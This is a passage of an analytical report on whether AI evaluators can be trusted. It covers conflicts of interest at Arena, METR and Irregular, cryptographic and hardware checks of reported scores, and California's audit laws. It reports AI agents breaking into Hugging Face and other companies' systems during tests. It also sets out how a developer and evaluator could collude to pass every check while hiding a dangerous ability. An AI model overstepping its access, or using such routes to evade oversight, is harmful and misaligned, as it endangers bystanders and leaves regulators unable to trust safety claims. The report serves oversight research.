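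Arena rejected most of this. It replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that providers may test several variants, so a reader could have missed the most important part of the existing policy.

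The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. The paper suggested a gain of 100 points or more, but Arena dismissed that figure, saying it came from a simulation with an arbitrary setting. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point advantage wins about 52% of contests against an otherwise equal rival, and one with a 100-point advantage wins 64%.

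Arena's calculation covers the case in which 27 variants are equally good, one scores best by chance, and fresh votes correct its score. If the variants differ, the winner will keep its lead, because the company has found the version that Arena's voters like most. Arena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Critics object that a company can tailor a model to Arena's voters without making it better at anything else. More votes cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the winner to keep winning on Arena.

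The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response, which stressed that Arena publishes a score only for the model a company releases. He thought this avoided the main point, because readers could also use the scores of the discarded versions to judge how well a company is doing.

The episode is better described as selective reporting by developers, which the evaluator's rules allowed, than as collusion. Arena did not hide the private testing, and the sources contain no evidence that it agreed with any company to mislead voters. In response to the criticism, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. It also now records changes to its methods in a public log (LMArena, 2025).

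### A risk report that companies could leave

METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is much closer to a safety evaluation. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

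The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could leave the study silently at any time before agreeing to the use of its private information. METR let them redact or anonymise that information, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting supporting details were redacted without being mentioned. METR sent the companies a draft for their information a week before publication, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

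METR disclosed all of this and stands by its conclusions. It also wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the study, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

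A careful author would leave out a weak and marginal claim anyway. But unflattering claims may have to pass a stricter test than flattering ones, in which case many individually defensible decisions could produce a report that is too mild. The missing comparisons also matter, because an insurer or regulator would want to know which company's safeguards were weakest, and METR had deliberately avoided drawing attention to that.

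The most troubling term let a company withdraw without readers being told, because a company would most want to leave when METR had found something bad. Readers know that four companies finished the study but cannot tell whether another started it and withdrew. A company could also benefit from this right without leaving, since METR had reason to keep every participant content until the end.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the study's breadth and access allowed METR to set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. That may well be true of the technical evidence, but better access to models does not remove the caveats about relationships, which concern what METR chose to publish.

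METR had a conflict of interest and disclosed it. Readers know in general terms what METR left out and why, so they are not being misled by a secret agreement. Capture is harder to rule out, because a captured evaluator would also stand by its conclusions. But METR could name particular decisions that its relationships with developers had influenced, which people can seldom do when their standards have drifted without their noticing.

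### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, who worked under a contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation.

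The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned only two, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report appeared on 26 August.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Redwood Research, which published the same report on its website, lists what they left out:

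- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

Each of these could have led to criticism of OpenAI's management, whereas the agreed questions were mostly about what the agents did. A narrow scope was also realistic for a visit of a few days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

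Within that scope, the investigators had generous but indirect access. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but they had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each record, and most of the records were extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

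OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on matters unrelated to confidentiality, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

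In June, METR said it had not softened the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report as a result of OpenAI's review. In August, METR acknowledged edits to the tone but did not say whether they made the report milder.

METR again acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and said both concerns had affected its decisions about drafting, edits and redactions. The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

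The report itself is some evidence for their view. It described a much larger and more disturbing incident than a company would want to advertise, and OpenAI twice supplied more data when it could have left the investigators with an incomplete account. As with the risk report, the evaluator had a conflict of interest and disclosed it. But OpenAI set the boundaries of the investigation, and readers should not take the report as a judgement on how the company handled the incident.

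### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for those investigators. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute is relevant here because evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff, although it is not about the content of any evaluation.

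Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information published claims about the design of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected that the three had passed secrets to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

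METR's investigation had also caused friction. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property.

The table sets out the two accounts, which come from the Journal's report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and the statements The Indian Express (2026) reproduced.

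| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing safety advocacy or work with outsiders |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt |
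| Confidential information | There was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described | None of them shared any outside the company |
| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason, though she had asked it to remove her access and had reported opening a message by mistake |
| Explanation | OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written account of what they had mishandled |

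Both sides accept that Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on an app OpenAI had not approved, but they disagree about whether secrets were shared and about OpenAI's motive. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but the deleted messages may have included the evidence that could have cleared him.

OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by describing the type of information involved, but it gave no more specific reason for the dismissals in the statement reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The blogger thezvi accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. The outsiders' opinion is not evidence of what happened. METR declined to comment.

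None of the defined labels applies on this evidence. Neither side accuses METR of misleading anyone. The researchers allege retaliation, OpenAI denies it, and no public document shows which account is correct.

The dismissals could weaken evaluations even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees may infer from a dismissal what a firm punishes, even if the firm didn't intend that message, just as others may infer from its hiring of lenient regulators that it rewards leniency. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If fear cut each person's chance of reporting a scheme from 5% to 2.5% a year, the annual chance of exposure for a scheme known to six people would fall from 26% to 14%.

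The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The researchers had asked for clear rules on how employees may deal with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also took up the matter, asking OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers.

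### One contractor's error, four disclosures

AI developers hire the Israeli start-up Irregular to test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered the systems of real companies during Irregular's tests. The test environment was supposed to be offline, but someone had enabled an internet connection by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays British and American press reports.

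The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed all the breaches were part of one issue and said it had informed the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) found that the developers then disclosed their cases separately, up to seven weeks apart. Google was the last to do so, confirming three breaches on 18 September after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. The public learned of those breaches about four months after they happened in May.

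The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided the breaches did not require public disclosure, on the grounds that the models had done no damage to the companies. Google says it notified the authorities and made sure all three companies knew. Irregular says it acted immediately and resolved all known problems on its side weeks before the September reports.

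The affected companies, which had the most direct interest, therefore learned of the error. Anyone relying on Irregular's tests also had reason to want to know about it, because a model with an unintended internet connection might solve a task in a way the test was not designed to measure. The error could have affected test results as well as bystanders.

The original mistake looks like an honest error, and Google, the developer, decided not to publish its case. Irregular had reason to keep quiet because the incident reflected badly on its own work and on four clients. It could also have stayed silent about all four out of ordinary client confidentiality, and nothing suggests that it agreed with Google to conceal anything. A joint plan among all the companies is particularly unlikely because three of the four developers disclosed their cases first.

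Sharing a contractor made it harder for developers to stay silent about breaches. Once one developer had described a breach during Irregular's tests, journalists had reason to ask whether Irregular's other clients had had one too. A developer whose evaluator had no other clients would not have faced that risk.

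## Technical checks that a reported evaluation took place

When OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath, readers could not check it because both the model and the problems were secret. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and statisticians have developed checks that could confirm such a score without anyone publishing the model or the problems. Some could also show whether the model the developer later released is the one that passed. But most of these checks are designed for two parties that distrust each other, and a colluding developer and evaluator do not.

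### Fixing the model and the questions in advance

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a file. A developer makes one by running the file of its model's weights (the numbers that training produced) through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and then publishing the string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string.

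The evaluator also computes a fingerprint of a file containing its questions, scoring code and pass mark. It first adds a long random string to the file so that the developer can't discover the questions by fingerprinting guesses until one matches. Both sides publish their fingerprints before the test. If the evaluator later has to show its questions to a regulator, the regulator can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that they haven't changed.

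A fingerprint proves that a file has not changed, but not that anyone tested the model. If a developer fingerprints only the weights, it can add web search or remove a safety filter after the test without changing the fingerprint. It could include the filters and tools, but then a harmless bug fix would change the fingerprint as completely as dangerous retraining would. A developer could also fingerprint ten versions of a model and later point to the one that did best, unless it had to name its release candidate beforehand.

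### Proving the score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing all the numbers that went into it. In an AI evaluation, the calculation is a run of the model on a test question, and the hidden numbers are the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe a procedure with four steps:

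1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct run must satisfy.
2. It runs the model on every test question in the ordinary way and saves the questions and answers.
3. For each run, it computes a proof that the answer came from a model with the published fingerprint.
4. It publishes all the proofs together, or makes one further proof of the total score, which keeps the individual answers private.

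Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the model's weights. A developer that invented a score or ran the test on a different model could not produce valid proofs.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that it obtained the weights by training on a committed dataset. The developer can then answer questions about the data as well as the model. In one demonstration, the researchers checked a training set of about 1,000 flower pictures for images resembling a copyright holder's, for $108. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it does not detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the data before the developer committed to it.

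The main obstacle has been the computing time and storage that the proofs require. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. The model produces one token per step, so proving 100 answers of 100 tokens each would take 322 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

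Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation have since become much faster to generate. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, which works out at 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. The earlier system zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long per parameter per token, though part of the gain comes from a faster chip.

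Older estimates can also make these proofs look slower than they are. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, because proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds. *Sable* gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, which implies that the 803-second proof covered about 2,000 tokens. Once an answer exists, a developer can prove all of its tokens in one pass, so the proof would take about 13 minutes instead of 18 days.

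Frontier evaluations would still take a long time to prove. At the new speed, proving one attempt at a cyberattack exercise with a budget of 100 million tokens would take 18 to 28 days on one chip, even for a model of 32 billion parameters. It would probably take longer, because the proving time per token rises with the length of the text the model is working on. *Sable* also doesn't yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, but on texts of only 1,024 tokens.

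Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to a record of every intermediate value in a run and then reveals only the values along one path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with seven billion parameters. The method gives less certainty than a full proof, because a developer that tampered with a small part of the run might escape a single check.

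### Proving the score with hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a statement of which program it loaded, signed with a key that only the manufacturer could have put there.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run safety tests in such a sealed area, called an enclave. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key, and the chip attests to both. The developer encrypts its model with that key and sends it to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with fingerprints of the model, code and questions. Later, a customer who sends questions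 to an enclave can receive an attestation that the answers come from the model that received that score.

The prototype ran a Llama model with eight billion parameters on an ordinary processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Although that is nearly 50 times as expensive, a test of 1,000 questions with 500 tokens each would still cost only $29. It would take about three days.

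Memory was the larger problem. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model's weights to fit it into the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a lower limit on how much text the model could process. The protocol can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the two may still score differently. In a test for dangerous abilities, a weaker copy would make the released model look safer than it is.

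Newer hardware removes much of this problem. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described sealed computing on GPUs as limited to one chip at a time. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a sealed test can run on several at once.

Hardware attestation requires trust in the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes it harder to fake a score but easier to leak the model and the test questions, because one broken enclave would expose both. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody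 wants to trust a chip maker, and hardware attestation where the parties accept that trust.

### Secret questions and secret models

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that both sides of an evaluation have secrets worth protecting. A developer wants to protect its weights, architecture and training methods, while an evaluator wants to keep its questions from the developer, which might train on them, deliberately or by accident. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

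In current practice, the developer's secrets are much safer than the evaluator's. Evaluators usually send their questions to the model through the developer's servers. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no record of what is sent, but an evaluator can't verify that. The zero-knowledge proof systems of South and colleagues and of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do not solve this problem, because the developer computes the proofs and therefore sees the whole test. A hardware enclave can protect both parties' secrets, and in the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, neither party sees what the other sends into it.

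Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced their emissions only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect one.

Keeping evaluation methods secret from developers can also hinder honest evaluators. After one early evaluation, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information.

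Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the public to judge the test. A fingerprint shows that a test has not changed, but not whether it was a good test, so someone other than the evaluator and the developer has to read the questions. No technology can stop an evaluator from giving the developer a copy of them.

### Whether the public gets the model that passed

A developer might test one model and release another, much as smog technicians in Mexico City tested clean "donor" cars in place of polluting ones. Customers could use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware enclaves to check directly that the released model is the one that was tested, but few AI services offer either. Outsiders can instead use statistical tests to compare the two models' answers.

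Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask both models the same questions several times, since a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They then count the positions at which two answers contain the same token and calculate:

distance = average agreement within the first model's answers + average agreement within the second model's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two

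Suppose that two answers from the tested model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the released model. If an answer from the tested model matches one from the released model at only 9 positions on average, the distance between the models is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the researchers can pool all the answers and repeatedly split them into two groups at random. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of at least 6, they conclude that the models differ.

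Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. A mismatch does not prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

Two more recent methods deal with harder cases. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish a swapped model from an honest change of settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for services that use the wrong model for only some of their answers.

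| Method | Sample | What changed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 answers to each of 25 questions | Weights compressed or answers watermarked | 77% (median) |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 answers to each of 25 questions | Llama model with 70 billion parameters replaced by one with 8 billion | 75% |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 answers | Different model | 78% |
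| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 answers | Same model, much more or less reasoning | 61% |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 answers | Same model, slightly different randomness | 8% |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 queries | One answer in ten from another model | 33% to 100%, depending on the models and questions |

An outsider can improve the odds of detecting a swapped model by collecting more answers, but repeated testing also produces false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold, someone who tested an unchanged model every day would wrongly report a swap about 18 times a year.

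The 61% in the table is more of an advantage than a fault for a safety certificate, even though the model has not changed. A model that reasons for longer may be able to do more harm, so a regulator should want to know if the developer certified it at one reasoning setting and sold it at another.

A developer could also swap models for only some questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that chooses which model answers based on the question or the customer's history, and concludes that test questions must look like ordinary traffic. Even then, rare swaps are hard to find. If one answer in a thousand comes from another model, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one such answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns against treating a pass as a certificate that a service is faithful, because the comparison covers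 only the sampled answers.

To check that a secret model is the version that passed evaluation, an outsider also needs answers from that version for comparison, and only the developer and the evaluator have them. If the two collude, they can supply answers from the released version and claim they came from the tested one. An outsider who collects answers on the day of release can detect later changes, but not a swap made before then.

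South and colleagues propose a stronger check, in which a customer can challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the certified model. The developer does not have to prove every answer. If another model produced 1% of the answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the developer could not validly prove.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

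A developer that recognises an auditor's questions can change the answers it gives the auditor without changing its model. Researchers have studied this mostly in fairness audits, where they call it fairwashing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

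Very few false answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor checks whether a system approves men and women at equal rates, and allows a small gap. To hide a larger gap, the provider has to change at least this many answers:

(true gap − allowed gap) × number of people in the smaller group

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single source of answers can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The auditor learns only that the answers it received were fair, which may not be true of the answers customers get. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a provider that exceeds the allowed gap between the two groups by one percentage point needs to change only two answers to pass.

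Godinot and colleagues' remedy is to hide the audit in a crowd. The provider has to answer a much larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commit to all the answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read 400 of them without revealing which. It also plants a few "canaries", questions whose true answers it already knows, for example because it asked them as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching the provider is

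1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)^k

where k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the provider that changes two answers out of 400 has a 2% chance of being caught. If it doesn't know which 400 answers count, Godinot and colleagues' formula shows that changing 220 of the 2,000 is enough to pass with 95% probability. That raises the chance of being caught to 37%.

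The protection is weaker against a provider willing to risk failing. The 220 changes give it a 95% chance of passing, but about ten would bring the gap across all 2,000 answers down to the limit and give it a roughly even chance of passing, again with only a 2% risk of being caught. Godinot and colleagues' own experiments also show little protection when one group is small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

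Other defences rely on what the auditor knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) compares the provider's answers with the auditor's expectations, which works only if the provider doesn't know those expectations. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) requires the provider to give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and the auditor to know what type of model the provider is using. The auditor can then work out which models fit the answers so far and how much their fairness could differ. This helps with simple models, whose answers to some questions limit their answers to others, but a large language model is so flexible that a few hundred answers rule out very little.

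These methods would be awkward to apply to tests for dangerous abilities. Hiding 400 yes-or-no decisions among 2,000 takes little extra work, but hiding one week-long hacking exercise among five would take five times the work. The developer would also see all the candidate questions, and could train its model to do badly on them.

### One certificate, four checks and two dishonest parties

Suppose a developer and an evaluator want to certify that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. Both know that the model can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work when it has web search. In a private trial without web search, it correctly answers 31% of 200 very obscure questions. They then agree to count any score below 40% as safe, and begin the official evaluation.

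An evaluation can pass technical checks even if the developer and evaluator have colluded to use obscure questions that keep the model's score low. Suppose a model must score below 40% to pass. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model it will release, and the evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the questions, scoring code and threshold. An enclave runs the test and attests that the model answered 62 of the 200 questions correctly, or 31%. After the release, a statistician compares the public model's answers with saved answers from the tested model and finds no difference, because they are the same model. Adding a hidden audit set doesn't expose the collusion either. The developer submits the model's answers to 1,000 equally obscure questions without knowing which 200 will count, and has no reason to change any of them because the true answers already pass.

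The certificate passes all four checks. The evaluator also ran a second test, with web search, in which the model gave usable guidance. The evaluator ran that test outside the enclave, never published a fingerprint of it, and left it out of the report.

| What the two parties might do | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Invent the score | A zero-knowledge proof or hardware attestation |
| Replace the questions after the test | The evaluator's commitment |
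| Test a tamer model than the one released | Proofs or attestations for the public model's answers |
| Leave out web search | None of the four, unless the certificate has to cover the product's tools |
| Choose questions too obscure to reveal the danger | None of the four |
| Set the threshold after a private trial | None of the four |
| Omit the second test | None of the four |

The checks would rule out the crudest misreporting and the simplest staged evaluations. Two parties intent on deceiving would use the methods in the last four rows. Registering the threshold in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, does not help here, because the parties registered it after their private trial. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

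Omitted tests are the hardest to address by technical means, because proof that one test took place doesn't show that there were no others. If every copy of the model ran only in enclaves that logged each evaluation, a missing entry would be suspicious. But the developer has the weights and can run them outside the enclaves, on any computer it owns.

The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues allows a regulator to read the questions before the evaluation, so the regulator could stop the weak test and the lenient threshold. It would need biologists who could recognise that the questions were too obscure and would ask why the test left out web search.

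The commitments would be more useful if someone later misused the model. An evaluator that had published a fingerprint could not replace its 200 questions with better ones after an attack, the way KPMG's staff revised their audit papers before an inspection. Investigators who obtained the questions could show that the test was weak, but they would still need records of the private trial or a witness to show that both parties knew it.

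## What laws and standards require of AI evaluators

Unlike cryptography, a law can make an evaluator keep its records, protect employees who report a false certificate, and punish the people who signed it. By December 2026, California and Illinois had passed laws on AI audits, the European Union had rules for outside evaluators, and six American technology companies had made voluntary promises. The exact wording of these laws, rules and promises determines which kinds of collusion they rule out.

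### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a state credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 813 had stalled in committee in May 2025 before lawmakers revived it in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Both bills changed a great deal before he signed them.

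From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), also sets rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not audit a developer if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
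- It may not evaluate a system, control or assessment that it helped to design or run.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

The ban on reviewing one's own work has some support from the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which advisers stayed biased after arguing for one side.

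The 12-month bar on job moves covers people who go from the developer to the auditor, but a developer that wants to reward leniency would hire from the auditor. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. AB 1405 as signed bars them only during the audit, so an auditor can ask the developer for a job as soon as the audit ends. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, conditions on such moves work better than a ban, but AB 1405 sets none once the audit is over.

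The law also states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. It does not mention the hope of being hired again, which DeAngelo thought gave clients their power over auditors. Free tokens or early access to a model might count as an "other interest", but the agency or a court would have to decide.

### Controls, not models

A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework is probably conducting one. An evaluator that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may not be, because it measures the model rather than the developer's controls. If it is not, the rules on conflicts would not apply to many of the evaluations that developers cite in their system cards.

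Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. One defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Another, described in a California Assembly analysis, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final wording, an auditor accused of missing a dangerous ability could argue, as TÜV Rheinland did about the PIP implants, that its job was to inspect the process. Its argument would be stronger than TÜV Rheinland's because the statute itself defines the job that way.

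The auditor gives its report to the developer. The report must state the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, any gaps in the access the auditor received, and any matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess. But if the auditor and developer leave web search out of the scope, the auditor can argue that a report that never mentions web search discloses everything required.

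AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. A developer could therefore commission three audits, show its customers the best one and keep the others private. The auditors would have to keep their records for ten years, which would help an investigator who already knew that the other two audits existed.

The law gives licensed accountants an easier route by treating them as meeting its requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The easier route may do little harm because those standards are detailed and long established, though KPMG's staff revised their files for inspectors while working under professional standards.

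### Who would find out, and what would happen

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, but it doesn't have to inspect auditors routinely or repeat any of their work. The state would therefore depend mostly on reports from people inside the auditing firm. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or retaliate if they do. At a small evaluator where only the director knows about an understanding with a developer, there may be no employee who could report it.

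Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine and places no duties on the developer, which does not have to give the auditor access, answer its questions truthfully or reveal that it has replaced an earlier auditor.

An older California law, SB 53, partly fills this gap by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that advertised a certificate it knew to be false might break that rule, but a $1 million penalty would hardly deter a developer that stood to lose $100 million from an honest report.

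Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still takes effect in January 2029, so auditors will be able to keep working without registering for 13 months after the register opens.

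### What an audit is worth in court

Under the explicit terms of SB 813, California does not require developers to have an audit (signed text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). The law does give audited developers some help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

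The first AI version of the bill would have made certification a defence to liability for personal injury or property damage. A later version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person rebutted that presumption.

The change weakens the incentive to collude by making a false certificate worth less. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm that leads to a $1 billion lawsuit, and the developer would lose 60% of such cases without a certificate. A certificate that provided a complete defence would be worth $60 million to the developer. One that only reduced its chance of losing to 50% would be worth $10 million. If the evaluator receives 30 cents of each dollar the developer spends on favours, the reward needed to keep the evaluator honest falls from $18 million to $3 million. But a less valuable certificate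 also gives honest developers less reason to pay for a serious audit.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A system that gave companies a strong legal shield based on an audit no one checks would be an example. This criticism applies less to SB 813 as signed than to its early drafts.

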